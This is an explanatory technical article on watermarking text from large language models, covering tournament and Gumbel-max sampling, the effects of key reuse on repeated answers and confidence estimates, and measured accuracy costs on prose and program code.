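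Extra layers help the detector, up to a point. Omidi and colleagues give the expected score of the chosen token in one layer as (3 − C)/4, where C is the chance that two draws from that layer's input distribution produce the same token. When three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, C is 0.38 and the expected score is 0.655, against 0.5 for unmarked text. When "Berlin" has a probability of 99.9%, C is 0.998 and the expected score is 0.5005. Each layer concentrates the probabilities and raises C for the next one. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) gives this loss of entropy as the reason later layers add less signal.

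Once the choice of token is settled, further layers add only noise to a detector that averages all the scores. On 100-token answers from Gemma-7B, an open Google model, Omidi and colleagues found that the detection rate rose from 4% with one layer to 88% with 28, then fell to 1% with 100. A detector that gives later layers less weight, or one trained on marked and unmarked text, avoids most of the fall. A provider can choose the number of layers to improve detection without lowering expected accuracy, though the layers also make repeated answers more alike.

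### Why a third candidate distorts the distribution

The software can also draw more than two candidates for each match. Suppose it draws three and gets A, A and B. Both copies of A have the same score, so when the scores of A and B differ, B wins half the time. A fair pick among the three would choose B only a third of the time. The match therefore raises the chance of choosing the token with fewer copies, which is usually the less likely one. This cannot happen with two candidates, because they are either one copy each of two tokens or two copies of the same token.

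With n candidates, a token's probability becomes p(x)(1 − G)ⁿ⁻¹ if it scores 0 and p(x)[1 − (1 − G)ⁿ]/G if it scores 1. The table gives the results for the step with a 1% chance of error and for the chain of 20 such steps used earlier for the green-list watermark, assuming one layer and only two possible tokens.

| Watermark | Average error per step | All 20 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| None, or two candidates | 1% | 82% |
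| Three candidates | 1.24% | 78% |
| Green list, δ = 2 | 2.3% | 63% |
| Very many candidates | 25.5% | 0.3% |

With very many candidates, at least one always scores 1, so a token that scores 1 always wins. The layer then bans every token that scores 0, like the hard green-list watermark that Kirchenbauer and colleagues gave up.

The extra candidates make the text easier to detect. For probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the expected score of the winner rises from 0.655 with two candidates to 0.73 with three. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that a provider can only trade distortion for detectability in whole steps, because the number of candidates must be a whole number. They also tested stronger distortion on Ministral-3-14B, an open model, and found that SynthID-Text's quality deteriorated significantly. That result is not evidence against the two-candidate version in Gemini, but it would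 matter if a provider added a candidate to improve detection.

### Repeated phrases within one answer

The proof so far covers one token at a time. When a phrase recurs within an answer, the seed and scores repeat. If the three candidates for the next token have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 both times, an ordinary model chooses the same token twice 38% of the time. One tournament layer with repeated scores raises that to 43%, and with 30 layers the model usually chooses the same token both times.

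SynthID-Text uses the standard fix of leaving such tokens unmarked. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) notes that repeats are rare once the context is three tokens or longer, so the rule removes little of the signal. Google's documentation for the open-source version gives a different reason for the rule, which is that it improves detection. That version checks for repeats only within a limited history, whose length the operator sets. A phrase that recurs after a longer gap would get the same scores again, so the guarantee for whole answers holds strictly only if the history covers the whole answer.

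### Nearly 20 million responses

Google tested the two-candidate version on Gemini users by sending a random fraction of their queries to a watermarked model and an equivalent number to an unwatermarked one. Users could give any response a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and Dathathri and colleagues computed each rate as a share of all feedback. The thumbs-up rates of the two models differed by 0.01%, according to the passage of their paper quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All*. Neither that difference nor the difference in thumbs-down rates was statistically significant.

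These figures come from real users of a live product, where an engineering mistake could have done damage that could not be predicted from theory. A failure as severe as the one at WaterBench's strongest settings, where the green-list watermark left Llama 2 almost unable to follow instructions, would have shown up at once. So the test is good evidence that the watermark worked as designed in Gemini and that users were about as satisfied with it as without it.

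The live test is much weaker evidence about reasoning. A user who gets a wrong figure for the area of a room may well click thumbs-up because the answer is clear, polite and quick. People often ask a chatbot for a derivation because they can't produce it themselves, so they are poor judges of whether a step is flawed.

Satisfaction ratings from the general public could easily miss a three-point loss of accuracy on calculations, which would be a serious defect for anyone using the model for arithmetic. As a rough calculation, suppose that 5% of rated answers depend on a calculation, that the watermark makes an additional 3% of those wrong, and that a third of the affected users notice and give a thumbs-down instead of a thumbs-up. The thumbs-up rate would fall by 0.05 percentage points. If 70% of all ratings are positive, it would take about 6.7 million ratings in each group for that drop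 to equal two standard errors. Google had about 10 million responses in each group, so users would have had to rate two thirds of them.

Separate rates for code, mathematics, factual questions and creative writing would at least show whether a loss in one area was masked by results in the others. Nemecek and colleagues object that Google ran the evaluation itself and reported only aggregates, so nobody outside the company could check it. They add that the test used only the non-distortionary configuration, for which theory already predicts equal quality. The null result was therefore expected. It confirms that nothing went badly wrong in the implementation, but it can't be generalized to a configuration with more candidates or to another company's system. *Watermarking* (2026), a paper on auditing providers under the EU rules, carefully describes the finding as no statistically significant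 degradation in the feedback measures that Google reported.

### People comparing answers side by side

Dathathri and colleagues also ran a controlled study in which human raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to the same prompt. Anthropic summarises the result as showing no difference in quality. A direct comparison is more sensitive than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because raters can judge one answer against the other.

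404 Media criticized both tests, arguing that the people judging quality were not people who care about writing. It printed two answers from the paper's appendix, one using "respiratory failure" where the other has "cessation of breathing". These phrases are not interchangeable in every context. But two unwatermarked answers from the same model would differ in the same way, so the example is an objection to choosing words at random, which chatbots did before watermarking. The criticism of relying on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is fair, and it applies to accuracy at least as much as to style.

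In the quiz in Goedecke's *Readers can't identify watermarked AI text*, readers saw ten questions, each with three answers from Qwen3-30B, an open model, and tried to pick the answer that carried a SynthID-Text watermark. Guessing gives an average of 3.33 out of 10. The first 278 participants averaged 3.92 because the watermarked answer was option A in six of the ten questions and many people had clicked A throughout. After Goedecke reshuffled the answers, 73 new participants averaged 3.4.

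The quiz later reached about 4,700 responses, with an average score of 3.44. That is only about a tenth of a question above the score expected from guessing, but it is more than chance should produce with so many people, since two standard errors are about 0.04. Goedecke suspects that some readers still clicked A every time, which would now score 4. A shared preference for particular answers could have the same effect, because everyone saw the same ten questions. Readers who cannot spot the watermark still don't know whether the marked answer contains a wrong date, since a wrong date looks just like a right one.

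### Tests on open models

The live test on Gemini users was private, but Dathathri and colleagues also measured quality on open models, where anyone with the hardware can repeat the work. Nemecek and colleagues summarise the published results for distribution-preserving schemes as parity in both perplexity and human evaluation. These results are weaker evidence about reasoning, because perplexity can stay almost flat while a chain of calculations fails, as the green-list results showed. The main reason to expect reasoning to be preserved is the averaging argument, and the experiments check that its conditions held.

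Goedecke goes further and writes that the watermarking papers demonstrate that output gets no worse, but some of them do not test this. Omidi and colleagues, for example, study how detection depends on the number of layers and the type of score. They consider only the two-candidate setting, on the grounds that it preserves text quality, and report no measurements of quality. Their results help explain how strong the signal is, but citing the paper as evidence of unchanged quality would be circular, because it assumes that quality is preserved.

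Direct evidence requires tests with scored answers. The open-source release lets researchers run such tests without Google's cooperation, and Nemecek and colleagues have since run one on prose and code.

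## Repeated answers under one key, and confidence estimates

Most of the tests so far scored one answer per question, but many applications ask a model the same question several times and rely on how much the answers agree. The averaging argument doesn't cover these applications, because answers that share one key resemble each other more than ordinary answers do. The increase in similarity depends on the watermark and is largest for the Gumbel-max watermark.

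### The Gumbel-max rule

At each step, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to compute a number u between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. It converts each number into "Gumbel noise", g = −ln(−ln u), and picks the token x with the largest value of

ln p(x) + g(x),

where p(x) is the token's probability. A little algebra shows that the same token also has the largest value of u raised to the power 1/p, which is easier to work with. Here is one step with three possible tokens:

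| Token | Probability p | Keyed number u | u^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.002 |

The sampler picks B, although A is more likely, because the number computed for B from the key is high. The detector later checks whether the chosen tokens tend to have high keyed numbers.

Over random keys, each token x wins with exactly the probability p(x) that the model assigns it. For any number s between 0 and 1, a token's value u^(1/p) is below s with probability s^p. The other tokens' probabilities add up to 1 − p(x), so all of their values are below s with probability s^(1 − p(x)). The probability density of x's own value at s is p(x)·s^(p(x) − 1). The product of these two expressions is p(x) for every s, so integrating it over s from 0 to 1 gives p(x), the probability that x wins. In *GumbelSoft*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) prove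 the same result directly from the Gumbel form.

### One key, one answer

The key supplies all the randomness in this rule. If a user sends the same prompt twice, the probabilities and keyed numbers for the first token are the same both times, so the rule picks the same token. The same then holds for each later token, because the preceding text is also identical. The answers can diverge only when a run of tokens recurs within an answer and the software, following the standard fix, draws the next token with ordinary randomness. This rarely happens in short answers.

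Fu and colleagues sent 20 open-ended prompts to Llama 2 7B and another 20 to its chat version, repeating each prompt 50 times. They measured variety with self-BLEU, the overlap between each answer and the other answers to the same prompt, which equals 1 when the answers are identical. Self-BLEU was 1.000 for both models.

Sometimes even different questions share the same random numbers. vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models on servers, includes a Gumbel-max watermark whose seed depends on the last four tokens of the answer and, by default, not on the prompt. The first token of every answer therefore gets the same keyed numbers. If the model must reply with only "yes" or "no", it answers "yes" whenever its probability of "yes" exceeds a threshold T set by the key. Over random keys, T is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but a provider that uses one key has the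 same T for every question. If T is 0.9, the model answers "no" to every question on which it is less than 90% sure of "yes". Green-list watermarks had a similar problem on yes/no questions, where accuracy fell to chance with a few keys.

Tournament sampling keeps some true randomness because the software still draws a token from the probabilities that the last layer produces, but those probabilities are much more concentrated than the original ones. When two tokens are equally likely, two ordinary draws agree half the time, while the one-layer formula implies that two draws through the same 30 layers agree at least 89% of the time. Repeated answers under one key therefore vary less than ordinary samples, but they can still differ, especially when they are long.

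In *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) calculated how far one key moves the model from its own distribution. Under one key, the Gumbel-max rule puts all the probability on a single token x, so the new distribution overlaps the old one only by p(x). Since x wins under a share p(x) of keys, the average overlap is the sum of the squared probabilities, and the average distance is

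1 − Σ p(x)².

For probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this value is 0.62. For a token the model is 99.9% sure of, it is 0.002. A summarisation test used 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The average perplexity for a prompt differed between the Gumbel-max watermark and the unmarked model by 1.89, compared with 0.30 between two unmarked runs. A green-list watermark with δ = 2 differed from the unmarked model by 2.08, but for a different reason. Its answers still vary under one key, but the watermark shifts the distribution they are drawn from.

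### Calibration and three signals of confidence

The usual summary of how well a model is calibrated is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, compare each bin's average confidence with its share of right answers, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where bin b holds n_b of the n answers. If a model is 80% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 70 right, its ECE is 10 percentage points.

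A second measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 50% means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so halving every confidence would leave it unchanged but would make well-calibrated confidences too low.

A confidence estimate can come from token probabilities, from the confidence the model states in words, or from agreement among repeated answers. Watermarks affect these three differently.

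How well token probabilities work as confidence estimates depends on whether the interface reports them from before or after the watermark. In the green-list section's example, the wrong token has a probability of 10%, only that token is green, and δ = 2, so the model writes it 45% of the time. If the interface reports the original 10%, the figure is still a fair estimate of the chance that this token is right, because the key doesn't depend on which token is right. If it reports 45%, it overstates that chance by 35 points. With Gumbel-max sampling, probabilities from after the watermark would be useless, because every chosen token would appear with 100%. They would be nearly as bad after a 30-layer tournament.

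In practice, reported probabilities can come from before or after watermarking. Hugging Face's Transformers library can return both the raw logits and the scores left after all processing steps. Watermarking code often runs as one of those steps, so the processed scores would include its effect. Nemecek and colleagues point out that nobody outside Google or Anthropic can inspect the watermark configurations of Gemini and Claude. But if either company reported probabilities from after a long tournament, users would notice that almost every word appeared certain.

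A model's stated confidence is part of its text, so a green-list watermark can change it. If "80%" and "90%" are about equally likely, the colours of those tokens can affect which one the model writes. A distribution-preserving watermark adds no bias on average over keys, but a single key can still bias the stated confidence. For example, the figure might always follow the phrase "My confidence in this answer is", which gives the same seed each time. A model that would otherwise write "80%" half the time and "90%" half the time may then write "90%" every time under one key and "80%" every time under another.

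These errors cancel when averaged over keys, but the calibration error doesn't, because it takes the absolute value of each gap. Suppose the model in this example is right 85% of the time and both figures fall into the same bin. Without a watermark, the average confidence is 85% and the ECE is zero. Under either of the two keys, the ECE is 5 points. In general, the single-key ECE, averaged over keys, is never lower than the ECE of the unmarked model. This follows from the definition of ECE and doesn't show how large the effect is in a real system.

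Confidence estimates based on agreement among repeated answers are the most exposed to key reuse. The simplest, self-consistency, takes a majority vote and uses the winner's share as the confidence. A model may word the same answer in several ways, so Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, in a 2024 paper in *Nature*, used semantic entropy to detect made-up answers. The method groups answers that mean the same thing and computes the entropy of the group sizes. If eight of ten answers mean "Paris" and two mean "Lyon", the semantic entropy is 0.72 bits. If all ten mean the same thing, it is zero, and the method treats the model as certain. Both methods assume that the answers are independent draws.

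### Nine answers and a vote

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each of a set of yes/no questions correctly. Nine independent answers, put to a majority vote, are right 73% of the time. The size of the majority is also informative:

| Votes for the winner | How often | Vote share | Chance the winner is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 42% | 56% | 60% |
| 6 of 9 | 33% | 67% | 77% |
| 7 of 9 | 18% | 78% | 88% |
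| 8 of 9 | 6% | 89% | 94% |
| 9 of 9 | 1% | 100% | 97% |

The vote share here slightly underestimates accuracy, with an ECE of about 8 points. It still ranks the answers well, and the rare unanimous answers are nearly always correct.

Now suppose that one key makes all nine answers identical. Each answer is still right 60% of the time, so the averaging argument holds. But the vote is now right only 60% of the time too, and it is always unanimous. Every question therefore gets a confidence of 100%, so the calibration error is 40 points and confidence can no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

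The example somewhat overstates the benefit of voting because it gives every question the same difficulty. Real models answer some questions correctly almost every time and do no better than chance on others, and voting barely improves accuracy on either.

### What happens with ten answers from a real model

In *SOLO*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how vLLM's default Gumbel-max watermark affects self-consistency and semantic entropy. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, at temperature 1. They requested ten answers to each of 600 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 600 school maths problems from GSM8K, and repeated the test with three keys. In the table, "reasoning first" means that the model reasoned before giving its answer, and "JSON" means that it wrote the reasoning and the answer in separate fields of a structured data format. The AUROC column shows how well the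 vote share predicted whether the majority answer was right.

| Test | All ten answers identical, unmarked → marked | Majority vote right | AUROC of vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, short answer | 36% → 99.9% | 57.1% → 54.7% | 83% → 50% |
| Trivia, reasoning first | 2% → 88% | 63.5% → 59.4% | 87% → 52% |
| Trivia, JSON | 0% → 99% | 59.3% → 54.4% | 85% → 50% |
| Maths | 0% → 8% | 92.8% → 90.7% | 89% → 82% |
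| Maths, JSON | 0% → 23% | 92.8% → 88.3% | 91% → 76% |

On short trivia questions, the result was almost the same as in the nine-vote example. With the watermark, the vote share was practically always 100%, but the majority was right 54.7% of the time. Guo and colleagues did not report a calibration error, but these figures imply one of about 45 points. An application that answers only when all ten attempts agree would have answered 36% of these questions without the watermark. With it, the application would have answered nearly all of them and got about 45% wrong.

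Two attempts under the same key can reason differently and still give linked answers. If both reach the phrase "The answer is", the same keyed numbers decide both answers. Guo and colleagues call these shared phrases template funnels. They proved that the next token is the same in both attempts with a probability of at least (1 − d)/(1 + d), where d is the distance between the attempts' probability distributions, measured from 0 to 1. If d is 0.1, the tokens match at least about 82% of the time.

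This also explains why the maths problems were less affected. By the time a worked solution reaches "The answer is", the preceding arithmetic has usually determined the number. If one solution has arrived at 42 and another at 44, their next-token distributions have almost no overlap, so sharing random numbers can't make them give the same answer.

Adding a random string to each prompt is only a partial workaround, because vLLM's seed does not depend on the prompt. On short trivia questions, 81% of requests still returned ten identical answers, and the AUROC rose only to 62%.

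Guo and colleagues also tested tournament sampling in its standard setting, with 30 layers and two candidates per match. They computed how much of the normal disagreement between pairs of answers disappears under each watermark. On trivia questions, averaged over five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the fixed-key Gumbel-max watermark removed 85% of this disagreement and the tournament removed 44%. When the model reasoned first, 27% of tournament requests returned ten identical answers, compared with 67% for Gumbel-max and under 1% for schemes that keep the answers independent.

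According to a formula in the same paper, if a share c of the normal disagreement disappears, the variance of the vote share among K answers grows by a factor of 1 + (K − 1)c. With c = 0.44, ten answers have roughly the statistical value of two independent ones.

Majority-vote accuracy on trivia fell by 6.1 points under the fixed-key Gumbel-max watermark and by 3.7 points under the tournament watermark. Without a watermark, voting among ten answers instead of giving one raised accuracy by 5.5 points, so the Gumbel-max loss was larger than the entire gain from voting. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, which doesn't help when the answers are copies of each other. Its AUROC was about 86% without a watermark and fell by 27.8 points under Gumbel-max and by 9.2 under the tournament watermark.

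The results for maths are harder to interpret. The tournament lowered the accuracy of the majority vote in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test, by up to 5.9 points. Some loss is expected, because linked answers make a vote less useful. In three of the combinations, however, the tournament's answers agreed significantly less than unmarked answers did. Sharing a key can't cause that on average, because a watermark that preserves the distribution of each answer can only raise the expected agreement or leave it unchanged. The losses in those three cases must come from the particular keys or from the implementation. Guo and colleagues used only three keys and kept them fixed when they computed their margins of error, so their data can't separate the two explanations. These results are good evidence that key reuse distorts confidence, but weaker evidence about accuracy on maths.

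The study has other limits. It left out green-list watermarks and tested only fairly small models. It used temperature 1, and at lower temperatures unmarked answers agree more, so there is less disagreement for a watermark to remove. It measured only agreement among answers, so the effects on token probabilities and stated confidence described above remain deductions from how the watermarks work.

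### Restoring the variety

Giving each answer in a batch a different key makes the answers independent, but the detector must then try every key. If each key falsely flags 1% of unmarked texts, ten keys would flag 9.6% and a hundred would flag 63%. To keep false alarms at 1% with ten keys, the detector has to raise its threshold from 2.33 to 3.09 standard deviations, which causes it to miss some marked texts. Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that key reuse is therefore unavoidable in practice, since a provider can't give every answer its own key and still find the watermark.

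Other remedies restore some true randomness to the choice of token. Fu and colleagues' GumbelSoft watermark divides the sum of log-probability and keyed noise by a temperature τ and samples a token from the softmax of the result, rather than picking the token with the highest sum. At τ = 0.3, self-BLEU fell from 1.000 to 0.745 for the chat model and to 0.158 for the base model, and detection was about as good as before. Fu and colleagues give no self-BLEU for unmarked text, so it is unclear how much of the normal variety GumbelSoft restores. In another test by the same group, leaving a random 40% of tokens unmarked lowered the chat model's self-BLEU to between 0.68 and 0.69 but made the watermark noticeably harder to detect.

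GumbelSoft, however, no longer preserves the distribution of a single answer. In the base-model test, its text at τ = 0.5 had a perplexity of 14.1, compared with 11.6 for unmarked text. Guo and colleagues found that it reduced majority accuracy on trivia by more than 4 points at both settings they tried, a larger drop than with the tournament. An application that takes only one answer would be better off without this fix.

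vLLM offers a third option, which sends each token to a second key with probability λ. Two answers then use the same key at a given point with probability λ² + (1 − λ)². At the default λ = 0.1 that is 82%, and it can never fall below half. The AUROC on short trivia questions recovered to 69% at the default setting and to 76% at λ = 0.5, still short of the unmarked 83%.

Wu and colleagues propose the beta-watermark, which shuffles the vocabulary with the key, lines up the token probabilities in that order, and shifts probability from the first half of the line to the second. A parameter β sets how much probability the first half keeps. At β = 0 it keeps none, and at β = 0.5 there is no watermark. In the summarisation test with 100 answers per prompt, the perplexity gap was 0.38 at β = 0 and 0.31 at β = 0.3, close to the 0.30 between two unmarked runs. But raising β from 0 to 0.3 also lowered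 the detection rate on generated text from 95% to 41%.

Software can also make the answers to one request fully independent with a single key. It keeps one record of used contexts for the whole request, as Hu and colleagues and Dathathri and colleagues had described, and leaves a token unmarked if any of the ten answers has already used its context. However, answers to the same question share many phrases, so this method leaves many tokens unmarked. In one test on maths problems, only 53% of the positions that counted for detection still carried the watermark.

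The SOLO method of Guo and colleagues reduces this loss by building the context from the last two tokens and two others picked from the preceding 30 or so. Different answers then rarely produce the same context, which raised the marked share to 68%. The table compares the schemes on trivia across the five models. Its detection rates come from a separate test on maths problems in JSON format with Qwen2.5-7B.

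| Scheme | Normal disagreement lost | Change in majority accuracy (points) | Change in AUROC of semantic entropy (points) | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max, one key | 85% | −6.1 | −27.8 | 52% |
| Tournament, one key | 44% | −3.7 | −9.2 | 42% |
| GumbelSoft, τ = 0.3 | 31% | −4.8 | −6.7 | 53% |
| GumbelSoft, τ = 0.5 | 14% | −4.2 | −3.7 | 54% |
| Random choice among 16 keys | 5% | −1.6 | −0.2 | 29% |
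| Ten keys, one per answer | 0% | −0.7 | 0.0 | 33% |
| Record of used contexts | 0% | −0.3 | 0.0 | 29% |
| SOLO | 0% | −0.2 | −0.2 | 37% |

Every scheme that keeps the answers independent is harder to detect than the fixed-key Gumbel-max watermark. The tournament's detection rate is a lower bound, because Guo and colleagues used a simple detector that weights all 30 layers equally.

The guarantee for a record of used contexts, and for SOLO, covers only answers that the user requests together. Someone who asks the same question in ten separate chats, or software that makes ten separate calls, would still get answers that share a key. Extending the record to all of a provider's traffic would steadily use up the contexts available for marking.

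Verma, Phan and Trivedi also ran into this problem in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025), when they tried to pick the best of several watermarked answers. With one key, the standard Gumbel-max watermark gave the same answer to a prompt every time, so they had to add randomness.

How much this affects users of Gemini or Claude depends on how Google and Anthropic manage their keys, which Nemecek and colleagues note outsiders can't see. But outsiders could look for the effect itself. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which users repeated prompts, noticed how little the answers varied, and found out that the model was watermarked. Until providers disclose more, anyone who uses agreement among a watermarked model's answers to measure confidence should first check how often the agreed answer is correct.

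## Prose and program code under matched seeds

Program code gives an unusually clear test of whether a watermark damages a single answer, because a computer can run each program and check what it does. Code is also the text a watermark is most likely to damage. Many steps have only one or two acceptable tokens, and a single error, such as a missing colon in Python, can break the whole program. An odd adjective in an essay does much less harm.

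Researchers usually report pass@1, the share of generated programs that pass all the tests for their problem. Two common problem sets are HumanEval, which has 164 short Python functions to write, and MBPP, which has several hundred basic Python tasks.

### Marking only the uncertain tokens

*Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong et al., 2023) shows how a green-list watermark can break programs. In one HumanEval problem, the model's most probable token after "return" was "sum", which also appears in the reference solution. The watermark key put "sum" on the red list and "mean" on the green list, so the model wrote "mean" and the program failed.

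The remedy, SWEET, computes the entropy of the next-token distribution at each step and applies the green list only where the entropy exceeds a threshold. When the model is nearly certain of the next token, SWEET samples as usual. The detector skips the same low-entropy tokens because counting them would weaken the evidence of a watermark.

The researchers tested both versions on StarCoder, an open code model, with 20 or 40 programs per problem. They tried many settings and kept the one with the highest pass@1 among those that reached an AUROC of at least 0.9. AUROC is the chance that a watermarked program gets a higher detector score than a human-written one.

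| Test set | Unmarked | Green list on every token | Green list on high-entropy tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 33.4% | 25.3% | 32.6% |
| MBPP | 37.8% | 24.2% | 33.2% |
| DS-1000 (data science) | 26.3% | 8.6% | 18.8% |

Watermarking every token reduced the number of correct programs by a quarter on HumanEval and by two thirds on DS-1000. Leaving the low-entropy tokens unmarked recovered 90% of the loss on HumanEval, 66% on MBPP and 58% on DS-1000.

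The MBPP and DS-1000 figures make SWEET look better than it should, because the researchers required an AUROC of at least 0.9 but did not match the two methods exactly. With false alarms below 5%, the ordinary green-list detector caught 72% of marked programs on MBPP and 79% on DS-1000, against 55% and 65% for SWEET. On HumanEval, SWEET was ahead on both pass@1 and detection, catching 84% against 65%. In Java, the ordinary green list cut pass@1 from 31.5% to 9.5%, while SWEET cut it to 22.6%.

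To recompute the entropy, SWEET's detector needs the model and ideally the original prompt, which it will rarely have. Detection with generic prompts was worse but still beat the ordinary green list.

Lee and colleagues also tested a distribution-preserving scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues. As theory predicts, its pass@1 stayed within 0.3 points of the unmarked model's on all three test sets. But its detector performed near chance, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.55. The model ran at a temperature of 0.2, which leaves little randomness for a key to control. Raising the temperature to 1 lifted the AUROC to about 0.74, but on HumanEval it also cut the unmarked model's pass@1 from 33.4% to 18.3%, a bigger loss than the green-list watermark caused.

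### Leaving the syntax alone

Entropy is an imperfect guide to which tokens a watermark can safely change. *Marking Code Without Breaking It* (Kim, Park and Han, 2025) measures the entropy of different kinds of token in Python programs. Keywords such as "if", "not" and "return" had the highest average, 2.81 on a stricter version of MBPP, compared with 1.98 for names, numbers and other ordinary tokens. A model may be unsure whether to write "and" or "or" even when only one is right.

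STONE tries to leave syntax tokens, such as keywords, operators and brackets, unmarked. At each step it draws a provisional token. If that token is syntax, STONE leaves the probabilities unchanged. Otherwise it applies the green list and draws again. The protection is only partial, because the second draw covers the whole vocabulary and a green keyword gets the same boost as a green variable name.

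With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open code model, STONE's pass@1 on a stricter version of MBPP was 57.1%, against 50.2% for SWEET and 49.9% for a watermark that applies a green list to every token. The gap was much smaller on a stricter version of HumanEval, where the scores were 58.7%, 57.4% and 57.3%, in the same order. In Java they were 44.5%, 41.3% and 38.7%. The comparison tables have no row for unmarked code, so they show that STONE does less damage than the other two methods but not how much damage it does.

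STONE looks weaker on detection. In *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, Choi, Gao and Duan (2026) re-ran it after correcting three errors in its published software, one of which kept the green list the same at every step. Even with a fairly strong δ of 2, only 42.8% of marked programs were detected at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Yu, Liu and Li (2026), in *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals*, compared seven watermarks over a range of strengths. They averaged each detector's F1 score over the range of pass@1 that every method could reach. F1 combines the share of marked programs a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. STONE had the lowest average in ten of twelve Python tests, usually about 0.67. At a 1% false-alarm rate, with equal numbers of marked and unmarked programs, an F1 of 0.67 means catching about half of the marked ones. Yu and colleagues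 suggest that STONE leaves too few tokens to carry the watermark. Their own method, which boosts only tokens that the language's grammar allows and boosts names and values twice as much as syntax, had the highest average in all twelve tests.

SynthID-Text was also tested on code, in a distortionary setting with five candidates per match. It did worse than the ordinary green list in eleven of the twelve tests. These results are not evidence against the two-candidate version that Google uses in Gemini.

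### Three answers to every prompt

Nemecek and colleagues tested the two-candidate version on prose and code. They ran the open-source SynthID-Text on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 500 open-ended questions and 364 programming problems from HumanEval and MBPP.

Each question had three generated answers: one watermarked, one unmarked with the same sampling seed (the number that fixes the ordinary random draws), and one unmarked with a different seed. Comparing the watermarked answer with the unmarked one from the same seed isolates the watermark's effect. The two unmarked answers differ only in their seeds, so comparing them gives the seed control.

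The researchers also decided in advance how small a difference would count as no difference. This matters because a test that finds no significant effect may have been too small to detect one. An equivalence test requires the whole confidence interval to lie inside a range chosen beforehand. They allowed perplexity to change by up to 5% in either direction, a judge to prefer the watermarked answer 45% to 55% of the time, and pass@1 to change by up to five points.

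The results on prose were as follows, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Measure | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity change, watermark | −0.3% (−2.2 to +1.6) | −0.3% (−2.7 to +2.3) |
| Perplexity change, new seed | 0.0% (−1.9 to +2.0) | +1.5% (−1.3 to +4.3) |
| Win rate of watermarked answers | 0.501 (0.484 to 0.518) | 0.515 (0.490 to 0.540) |
| Similarity in meaning, marked and unmarked | 0.946 | 0.927 |
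| Similarity in meaning, two unmarked runs | 0.945 | 0.928 |

Every interval fell within its bounds. On Llama, switching the seed changed perplexity more than adding the watermark did. The judge read each pair in both orders so that any preference for the answer shown first would cancel out.

This is good evidence that the watermark does not affect fluency or general quality, but weaker evidence about accuracy. Perplexity can stay flat while factual errors increase, as the green-list results showed, and nobody checked the answers for errors. The judge was a language model that rated most pairs as ties, so it might have missed a small decline. The experiment included no deliberately degraded answers to test what the judge could detect. All the prompts were in English.

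### The code results

Each model wrote ten programs per problem in each of the three conditions, or 3,640 programs per condition. For Gemma, 61.8% of the watermarked programs and 61.4% of the unmarked ones passed their tests. The difference was +0.4 points, with an interval from −1.4 to +2.1, well inside the bounds. The seed control changed the pass rate by −0.6 points.

On Llama, 60.7% of the watermarked programs passed, compared with 63.8% of the unmarked ones. The interval around this 3.1-point loss excluded zero and extended just past the five-point limit, so the test did not establish equivalence. The seed control showed no comparable change.

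Nemecek and colleagues describe the drop as at most three points, but three is their best estimate, and the interval extends to slightly more than five. Failing on five more programs in every hundred would be a real problem for a provider, so the result deserves an explanation.

### Does the Llama loss contradict the averaging argument?

In theory, this version of SynthID-Text should cause no average loss, and sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain a loss this large. If the interval is roughly symmetric, it runs from about one point to just over five, so the estimate is about three standard errors from zero.

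However, the averaging argument applies to the average over all keys, and the detector scored prose and code with the same keys, so the experiment shows only what one set of keys did to each model. The effect of a single key largely averages out over varied questions, but programs open in similar ways and repeat the same short phrases, such as "for i in range(", so the key favours the same continuations each time.

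Suppose half of all solutions reach the same four tokens, after which the model chooses equally often between two continuations. One leads to a correct program 70% of the time and the other 58%. Without a watermark, these solutions are right 64% of the time. A key that makes the model nearly always choose the weaker continuation reduces that to about 58% and lowers the overall score by three points. A key that makes it choose the stronger one raises the score by three points. The average over keys is unchanged, but a test with a single key will show a gain or a loss.

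The Gemma results hint that the watermarked programs were not independent. The interval for the watermark's effect is 3.5 points wide, while the interval for the seed control is 1.4 points wide, even though both compare the same number of programs. The widths should be similar if watermarked programs behaved like ordinary ones from a new seed. Key reuse would explain the gap, since ten solutions that share random numbers resemble each other, which makes their average noisier.

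The choice of watermark key could also explain why only one model lost accuracy. The keyed scores depend on token IDs, which Gemma and Llama assign differently, so the same key pushes the two models in unrelated directions.

Lee and colleagues found an earlier difference in the other direction on ClassEval, a set of 100 problems that each ask for a whole Python class. With the distribution-preserving scheme, the share of problems solved in five attempts rose from 14% to 21%. They attributed the rise to the particular key sequence, which is plausible, although a gain of seven problems out of 100 could also be luck.

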